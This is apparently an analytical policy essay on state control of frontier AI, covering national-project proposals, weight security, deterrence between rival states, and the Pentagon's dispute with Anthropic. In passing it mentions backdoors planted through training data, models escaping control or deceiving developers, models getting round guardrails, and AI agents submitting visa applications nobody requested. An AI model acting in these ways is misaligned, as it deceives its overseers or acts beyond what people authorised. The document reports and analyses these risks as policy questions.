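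Harris and Harris acknowledge that a national project could fail in several ways. Many of the parts in American data centres come from China, so the project might install sabotaged equipment. If spies could tamper with the training data, they might plant a hidden instruction in the model, giving an enemy control of a weapon the United States had built. The model might also escape everyone's control. They discussed this risk with 12 current or former laboratory researchers, and typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ran from 10% to 80%.

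Harris and Harris share Kokotajlo's worry that success would leave a handful of people in control. An official appointed for four years might end up with more power than any leader in history. They still prefer an American project to a superintelligence under Xi Jinping, because they think the American one could at least have checks and public oversight.

Most of the energy, defence and security specialists consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the state could run such a project from day to day. Under the proposal, a department, probably Energy, would therefore supervise the project at a high level and closely monitor security, AI control and the chain of command, while companies built the models. Private investors would pay for much of the work and receive profits from models that were safe to sell. This would make the project affordable but bring back some of the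 commercial pressure that state control is supposed to remove.

### Distrust of the owners

Others want the state to take over AI companies because they do not trust their owners. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, made this case in an October 2026 column, which *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) reprints with a new introduction. He notes that OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of not being consistently candid, and that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but goes on developing it. People outside the companies can't tell whether such warnings are true or meant to raise the share price. Ackerman thinks that in either case the public should take the companies from their owners without compensation.

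In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) would have the government wait until investors reject the companies before nationalizing them. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes that taxpayers should own the industry if they have to rescue it. The former diplomat Ivo Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, wants governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology. Even Altman has said that building AGI might be better as a government project, though he didn't think this very likely (Futurism, March 2026).

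Distrust of the owners does not show that officials would be more careful. Ackerman complains that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State", but his plan would give the military operational control of data centres. The plan makes sense only under a very different government from the present one, and he hopes for that too.

### Protecting the weights

Better protection of model weights is the most concrete safety benefit that state control could bring. The think tank RAND has defined five security levels. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains them, with comments from their lead author, Sella Nevo. SL1 should keep out hobby hackers. SL3 should withstand criminal gangs, terrorists and disloyal insiders, and SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations. SL5 is for a model that those organisations make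 a top priority. They might spend years on it, attacking the network while also trying to recruit staff and tampering with hardware before delivery.

SL5 requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, in a building that blocks stray electromagnetic signals. An expert told Harris and Harris that reaching even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres.

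This is a good argument for state help with security, but a weaker one for state control of development. Nevo says most laboratory work does not need direct access to the full weights, so only small groups would have to follow the strictest rules. A government could help build secure storage for the weights and vet those groups while a company ran everything else. Harris and Harris want much better security at the companies even without a national project.

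Full state control would also make hiring harder. By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers originally come from China, and many might not get a security clearance. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than live in rural North Dakota.

A vault is also much less useful once people outside it start using the model. Nevo knows of no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its secrets, including its weights. This is a problem for the compromise of letting outside scientists test a secret model through a controlled connection. A private link for a few vetted testers should be much less exposed than a public service, but would still carry some risk.

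### Fewer developers and a power to stop

State control might also make agreements easier. A commenter under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early LessWrong post, argued that two governments have a reasonable chance of cooperating because they deal with each other repeatedly and can answer cheating with cheating. This is much harder with many private developers. If five American companies and one Chinese project agree to a limit, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all six comply is 53%. Merging the American companies into one project that is also 90% likely to comply raises the chance of full compliance to 81%. The racing model described earlier also predicts that adding teams can increase the danger.

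But the merged project might have worse aims than the companies it replaced. Another commenter expected a military or intelligence agency to give its AI a narrow task such as spying on a foreign leader or putting down a revolution.

A single project could also stop more easily. Aschenbrenner wants the option of using some of America's lead to delay the next system and work on safety. A merged project would have no American rivals to overtake it, so it could wait as long as it stayed ahead of China. Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt if it suffers a serious security breach, if tests suggest that superintelligence would be too hard to control, or if oversight is about to fail.

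Officials could be considerably worse than company leaders at judging when to stop, and state control could still be safer, because only one authority would have to judge correctly. Suppose that each of five companies has a 90% chance of recognising when to stop, and that the danger is avoided only if all five do. If they judge independently, the chance that all five do is 59%, slightly lower than for a single authority with a 60% chance.

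The result changes if companies can convince one another. If five companies each have a 50% chance of noticing the danger, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If that company could persuade the rest, or persuade a regulator with the power to halt everyone, five separate developers would be much safer than one project that depends on a single judgement. A government can have the legal power to stop AI development without running any of it. Aschenbrenner argues that regulation would be too slow when the situation changes every week. That may be true of detailed safety standards, but an emergency order to stop could be fast.

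### Recognising the moment

The power to stop is useful only if the people who hold it recognise when to use it. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which some alignment measurements look ambiguous and researchers wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Officials with a national security background have spent their careers reading intelligence reports, but few of them could judge the measurements for themselves.

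Even a good warning sign can be hard to act on. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of training runs would produce a dangerous system, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of those runs but also in 30% of the harmless ones. When the sign appears, the chance of danger is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. An official who will stop only if disaster is more likely than not will go ahead every time, so the power to stop will achieve nothing. An official who stops whenever the sign appears will halt a harmless run in about three of every four cases, and each false alarm will make the next stop harder to defend. Harris and Harris expect that genuine signs could be ambiguous and easy to dismiss, and that people in a race will be tempted by superficial fixes.

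The project's purpose would add to the pressure. The Commission proposes that the government set up a programme to win a race, and its director would presumably keep the job by going fast. Harris and Harris want the United States to have the option of not building superintelligence, but they think this depends on much better intelligence about China. To use that option, officials would have to recognise that their own system was dangerous and be confident that a rival wasn't about to finish first.

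Officials would also need accurate information from the laboratories. Researchers and officials both complained to Harris and Harris that some AI companies filter what they tell the government through their policy staff. A merger would not end this by itself, because the same managers might still stand between the researchers and the officials. Company leaders would not necessarily do better with full information, since many of the insiders in the study doubted that their own leaders would act on signs that a model was deceiving them.

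The case for a single authority therefore holds even if officials are somewhat worse than company leaders at recognising danger, provided that warnings reach them. But it fails if officials consistently mistake ambiguous warnings for reassurance, because there would be no other developer whose caution could make a difference.

### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted more control over AI without a new law would probably turn to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Under the Act, the president can make companies fill defence orders before other orders and can direct how they allocate scarce goods and services. It also allows the government to subsidise production and collect information from industry. President Trump used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to have General Motors make ventilators. President Biden used it in 2023 to make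 AI developers report safety tests of their most powerful models, a requirement that Trump revoked in 2025.

The government might use the Act to put military computing jobs ahead of a company's commercial ones. Ackerman goes much further in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter, Forever Wars. He proposes that the government wait until the AI companies need a rescue, then set contract prices so low that the deal is close to confiscation. But he admits that the law has limits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and the following year Congress declined to renew the part of the Act that let presidents requisition property. Ackerman hopes that creative lawyers could get around these limits, since presidents can declare a resource critical on their own authority and courts are reluctant to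 interfere in national security.

*A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rejects the popular view that the Defense Production Act lets the government nationalise industry or take over its management. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Both can be right, because a president can win large concessions from a company by threatening to use a law whose exact limits are uncertain.

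During the contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that he could invoke the Act, reportedly to obtain the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms. The Act lets the government make a company serve the military first, but it probably does not let the government make a company hand over its weights or build a model it has never sold.

Congress designed the Act to increase production, so it is also a poor tool for the most important safety purpose here, stopping a dangerous training run. A president might try to stop one by allocating its chips to something else, but this would stretch the law.

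In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Pentagon leaders then discussed using the Defense Production Act to press for his return, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive, but one official said it could force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would hurt its profits. The Pentagon denied that the conversations took place. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board himself, and Huang returned 11 days after resigning. This counts against the argument that state control would put protection against spies first.

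### The forecasts by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not arrived, but the government is not yet close to the Project he described. Its agreements with eight companies for its classified networks resemble the contractor relationship he expected, but the companies still compete, and Congress has not funded the programme that the Commission recommended. Kannegieter (2024) argued in Lawfare that the assumptions behind the forecast of AGI by 2027 needed more scrutiny. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, doubts that the government would organise such a consortium even if AI advanced as fast as Aschenbrenner expects.

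Politicians have been more interested in having the government own shares. Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the government board seats and the power to block harmful decisions, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which is hostile to the plan. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* opens with Trump's remark in June that he and Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics. Senior officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or a share of profits, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Under Sanders's plan, the government could use its power to block decisions to slow a company down, but as half-owner it would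 also profit from faster development.

The private market has kept growing. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, the same week Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies* (2026). Trump also said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details.

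The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Some of those chairs are also lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

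## The case against any single national programme

A national AI project could be dangerous even if the officials running it understood the technology as well as any researcher. Foreign governments might attack it out of fear. It would also put one authority in charge of work that several companies now do separately. People in other countries would be affected by the results without having had a say in the project.

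### Why rivals might sabotage it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the argument about foreign attack in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper of March 2025. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It goes roughly like this:

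1. A state with sole access to superintelligence could invent and build weapons much faster than anyone else. It might even find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival, and they would have no reason to believe a promise to use it peacefully.

2. The likeliest route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Since people would supervise very little of this, the developer might lose control of the result. Rivals are therefore in danger whether the project succeeds or fails.

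3. Rivals can do something about it. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

4. They will therefore threaten to wreck the project. They could start with covert tampering that spoils training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

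5. Every state can foresee this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim would retaliate. MAIM instead depends on striking before the feared project is finished, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think MAIM has to hold for only some years, until states have better ways to check on each other. Meanwhile, they want governments to explain what would provoke them, accept inspections and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

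That last recommendation is awkward for supporters of state control, whose most concrete promise is better protection. One commenter, defending the paper under an article by its critics, even counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between rivals. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be much less stable.

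### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States at the time. They also argue that China could steal American models, and that nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead would become much more valuable if AI began to speed up its own development. If AI allowed a decade of research in one year, which Sam Altman has raised as a possibility, a six-month lead would be worth five years of research at the old pace. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much automated research would speed up progress.

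Deterrence also needs a red line, an act that everyone knows will bring a response. A missile launch is unmistakable, but laboratories automate their research a little at a time, and no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that waiting until AI can do AI research on its own means waiting until almost the last possible moment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

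Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, and that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. This comparison is not very convincing, because a blackout is obvious to everyone at once, while a rise in the automated share of a laboratory's research from 80% to 95% isn't.

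The nuclear threat also weakens their argument. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would risk nuclear war if it launched a serious cyberattack on an American AI project. Its leaders might prefer to risk American superintelligence.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch training runs closely, so they could notice tampering and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also mentions war games in which the American and Chinese sides sabotaged each other's AI projects. Sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither, though there were only a few of these exercises.

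A delay may not deter anyone if the prize is large enough. Suppose a state values winning at 100 and loses 5 by trying. If sabotage has a probability q of stopping the project for good, the state's expected gain is 100(1 − q) − 5, so it gives up only if q is above 95%. If rivals would also do 50 worth of damage to its other interests whether or not the project succeeded, it would give up if q were above 45%. Broader punishment could therefore deter a state that sabotage alone would not, but it would also bring the two sides much closer to war. MIRI makes the same point without numbers.

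*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objects that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that keeps going. Mild early attacks would warn the state, protecting against worse ones would use up its resources, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They still think that in practice no state would press on whatever the consequences, but their fallback claim is more modest than the original, since it is only that MAIM could slow a dangerous project, which a determined superpower might still finish.

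Hendrycks and Khoja also say that many criticisms of MAIM are really about races to superintelligence, since faulty intelligence about a rival or a sudden breakthrough could start a war whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM. This seems right, and it makes the argument that a national project would provoke rivals stronger than the case for MAIM. If the threat of sabotage fails to deter a national project, a rival may still carry it out.

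An AI that could design its own successor would provoke rivals whoever owned the computers. Chinese leaders wouldn't be much calmer if the first one belonged to OpenAI, since Washington could take it over. The risk of provoking rivals counts especially against a national programme only if government ownership makes the project look more hostile. It probably does, particularly if the government has announced that it wants to win a race.

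Other strategies are meant to make coming second in the AI race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. A country that expected to survive a rival's success would have less reason to start a crash programme of its own.

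Wildeford and Delaney also describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, hardens its AI projects and makes its progress hard for enemies to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. A secret state programme would suit this strategy well, so the argument that such a programme is provocative will not persuade anyone who finds the strategy convincing.

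### Competition and freedom

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a mainly economic case against government control. He rejects both outright government ownership ("hard" nationalisation) and government shareholdings or profit-sharing ("soft" nationalisation) because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Nobody knows in advance which designs and businesses will work, so he wants many firms to try different ones. If the government owned the systems, officials would have to choose which firms to support, which technical methods to develop and which uses to allow. He also thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows a danger to free speech. He prefers to address the risks of AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

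Slower innovation wouldn't trouble people who fear loss of control, and many would welcome it. But competition can also help with safety, because a single programme that trained every model the same way would be more prone to the shared blind spots described earlier.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests the argument about freedom. Because Anthropic was an independent company, it could hold out for limits on military use, though it lost its classified work by doing so. The staff of a national programme could resign in protest, but there would be no company left to turn the military down. Competition left Anthropic free to refuse but did little to restrain the government, since eight other companies signed up.

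### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare), support a large national effort but want it to resemble the Apollo Moon programme. Matt Chessen is a RAND fellow and former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, whereas Apollo was a public, civilian programme that produced guidance and propulsion technology for both civilian and military use.

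Some critics of a single national programme fear that secrecy would destroy public trust. They count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, but say that its association with bombs and invisible radiation made people distrust it and greatly slowed its spread. A secret military AGI project might have the same effect on public trust in AI and on its adoption. They also warn that a contest to build data centres and power stations would favour China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

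Their programme would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers. It would also pay for safety research and for technical approaches that companies neglect, and it would present AGI to China as a peaceful scientific effort. Thierer's complaint about top-down plans applies to much of this programme.

Chessen and Martell's comparison with Apollo depends on their claim that AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology, whose benefits go to the country that uses it most widely, than a "wonder weapon". If so, a public civilian programme could well lower the tension. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, a civilian label would reassure nobody, especially since Chessen and Martell also describe the goal as AI "dominance". Apollo is a weak precedent for that goal, because the Moon landing brought the United States prestige but no power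 over the Soviet Union.

### An allied project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, thinks training costs may eventually exceed what almost any company can pay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares three ways to build advanced AI if that happens: a project led by large technology companies, an American national project, and a partnership of the US government with companies and democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get different levels of access. He admits the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

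He ranks the partnership first on five of seven tests: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a hostile race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. It comes second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. He does not add up the rankings, but doing so gives the partnership 10 and the other two options 16 each, where lower is better. He expects a national project to be safer and more secure than a company one, but more likely to provoke rivals and easier for its own leaders to misuse. A government that cared mainly about theft could therefore accept all his rankings and still choose a national project.

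He considers a process legitimate if people widely accept it as fair and its benefits spread broadly. Advanced AI might change society so much that it would need democratic consent, and several elected governments can provide more of this consent than one can. Allies would also make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret. They would need to know when each training run was starting and how much computing power it would use, and the partnership could share some of this information with an adversary as reassurance. Because the allies control much of the chip supply chain, they could also give the partnership a longer lead and more time for safety work.

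These advantages depend on how much power the allies would have. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions and to inform or consult its partners, who could leave if they objected. A departing ally could withhold money and future chips, but it could not take away a finished model, because the data centres would be in the United States under American guard. Its influence would therefore be weakest after a training run, when the most worrying decisions might arise.

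The partnership could also become a single programme run by several countries. In its later stages it might buy most or all of the best chips, which would reduce the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power further. He also rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, so the partnership would pursue a clear lead over China while trying to reassure it. The partnership also looks hard to achieve in late 2026, since Trump's threat to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad does not suggest much interest in sharing them with allies.

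### Buying instead of seizing

Governments usually buy the technology their armed forces need rather than build it themselves, which is a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's expectation that a government AGI project will happen whatever people think of it. Modern armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, and private firms supply most of them. Even for a stealth bomber, much of the supply chain is ordinary industry, and the government keeps only the sensitive designs and the last stages secret. Nuclear weapons are an exception, but if AI is mainly an ingredient in other systems, as steel and computers are, a government can rent a company's model and add its own secret data and tools.

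Belfield adds that buying the leading companies could cost trillions of dollars, that taking them without payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition, and that the US government has had little experience of large nationalisations for decades.

Unlike electricity, an AI model can be stolen and used elsewhere. A spy who copies a model's weights needs only chips to run it, whereas one who steals the plans of a jet engine still needs a factory. A government that regarded the weights as a decisive weapon would have a reason to take control of them that it never had with power stations.

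In 2026 the government mostly acted as a buyer. The Pentagon rents companies' models, and its plan to adapt some of them would keep only the last stage of production secret. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but the department moved its work to other suppliers, as a dissatisfied customer would. It could do so because other companies had suitable models. If one company were far ahead, the government might be less willing to switch. There are also options between buying a service and seizing a company, such as the federal shareholdings reportedly discussed.

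This is good evidence that state control is not inevitable, but weaker evidence of how a government would behave after the kind of shock Aschenbrenner predicts.

Opponents of a single national programme disagree about what should replace it, and Chessen and Martell object only to a secret, military one. Their main concerns compare with those of the other two camps as follows:

| Position | What it fears most | Whom it trusts to stop | What it wants disclosed |
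|---|---|---|---|
| A secret programme is less safe | A small team misses a fatal flaw, or its leaders seize power | Developers who face outside scientists and an informed public | Capabilities and the safety case, but not the weights |
| State control is safer | Companies race each other and let spies steal the weights | One accountable government authority | The project's existence and leadership, but not its methods or weights |
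| No single national programme | Rivals attack, or one government gains too much power | Several parties: rival states, allies who can withdraw, or independent companies under general laws | For Hendrycks and Belfield, enough about computing power and training runs for other states to check; for Chessen and Martell, a public programme |

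## Officials and laboratory scientists compared

Choosing between these positions means guessing how officials and specialists would behave if a system turned out to be dangerous. By late 2026 both groups had a record to judge by, though the companies' record is much easier to see.

### Speed and alignment at the Pentagon

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026). He told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

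He did not define "alignment", so the sentence is not clear evidence of ignorance. If he meant what researchers mean, he knew of the problem and thought it mattered less than falling behind. He may have meant something milder, such as a tool that does not yet fit its task, in which case the sentence is little evidence of his view of loss of control.

His practical instructions are easier to interpret. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring, and set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He asked for figures on speed, usage and effect on missions, but not a count of failures.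 He also ordered faster work on projects listed in a classified annex, so part of the strategy is secret.

The memorandum treats failure as a way to learn faster. That is sensible for planning software that miscounts spare parts, because somebody notices and the supplier fixes it, but it is a bad approach to failures that go unnoticed or can't be undone. The 30-day target also leaves no time for a three-month test. The 30 days do start at a model's public release, so outsiders have a few weeks to find flaws before the military depends on the model. They would not have that chance with a version that a company adapts in secret for the military.

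The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy's own strategy ranks the risks the same way. The Navy also plans to double its number of qualified data and AI engineers by the end of fiscal year 2029, which should improve its understanding of what it buys. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has complained that the department historically used too little AI.

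By June the White House sounded more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives. An executive order lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a voluntary review of them before release. A national security memorandum, issued four days later, requires "rigorous" testing of AI across the national security agencies. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that models had got around their guardrails, and partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding flaws in software. Officials therefore responded to evidence within months. But the same memorandum orders faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", so its effect depends heavily on who decides which barriers are unnecessary.

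Officials have sometimes been more cautious than a company. The Decoder reports that the US government at first stopped Anthropic from releasing its Fable 5 model publicly. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm Qihoo 360, thinks Washington wanted to keep the capability for itself. Either motive would mean officials took the model's power seriously, but only caution would be reassuring about safety.

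### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an independent office that checks whether weapons work before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By January 2026 it was back up to 45 posts, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's unit-by-unit figures for May 2025 add up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because they leave out two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which covered emerging technologies.

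The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for routine reasons, such as finishing their tests. But the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons, and the remaining staff told GAO that they had more work than they could handle, some of it outside their expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. The office's cyber unit also recovered to nine posts, after falling from ten to five.

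Testing a missile is very different from looking for hidden flaws in a language model, so the cuts are weak evidence about whether officials understand alignment. They are better evidence about how much the department's leaders want to hear bad news from independent testers. Hegseth defended his wider reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is coherent, since delivering a weapon late can also lead to deaths, but he had just cut the staff needed to measure the extra risk.

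### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and both sides' emails became evidence. Most of what follows comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the department still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

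Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Michael technical and political reasons. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. In surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI makes possible. He wrote that he was relying on his company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he deferred to the department on military operations.

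The Pentagon argued mainly that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. The government later added that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Three days after the meeting, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". On 3 March Hegseth issued formal decisions under two laws, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in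 Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges in the majority required only a reasonable security concern, not hostile intent. They relied partly on an agency's complaint that Claude had refused researchers' questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved such problems.

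In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion remains in force unless Anthropic wins.

The two rulings concern the government's powers and motives, so they do not settle whether Claude was reliable enough for the uses in dispute. The emails show that officials heard a specific technical warning from the people who built the model. The officials' reply was mostly about authority. They worried that a model would do less than they ordered. Anthropic also worried that it would do the wrong thing or more than they ordered, and making a model refuse less does not make it more accurate when it complies.

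Specialists and officials were each divided. Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI said it had similar red lines but relied on its contract and technical safeguards to enforce them. Seventeen former senior security officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, backed Anthropic in court. They argued that companies will avoid safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Similarly, a company that expects punishment for warning officials about what its model can't do would have a reason to tell them less.

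### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). On 4 October 2026 he nevertheless announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to study the risks of all AI, not only superintelligence, and coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth among the members, with the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. None of the four leaders comes from AI research. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, and Michael and Kupor made their careers in technology companies and investment.

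The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to make its recommendations, so they are due around 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last topic could include loss of control, or it could cover only who is liable when a model does harm. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

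An incident at Anthropic shaped the Force's first weeks. During tests between May and August, the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification from companies. Clayton said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the Force was considering making incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk (2026). Michael is to build the reporting system.

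These officials evidently understand that an AI system can do things nobody asked it to do. Their remedy is to make companies report the harm and answer for it. This suits incidents that are visible and repairable, as the visa applications were, but would not help much if a system concealed what it was doing. Michael's position is also awkward because he is responsible for both the warning system and the Pentagon's push to adopt AI faster.

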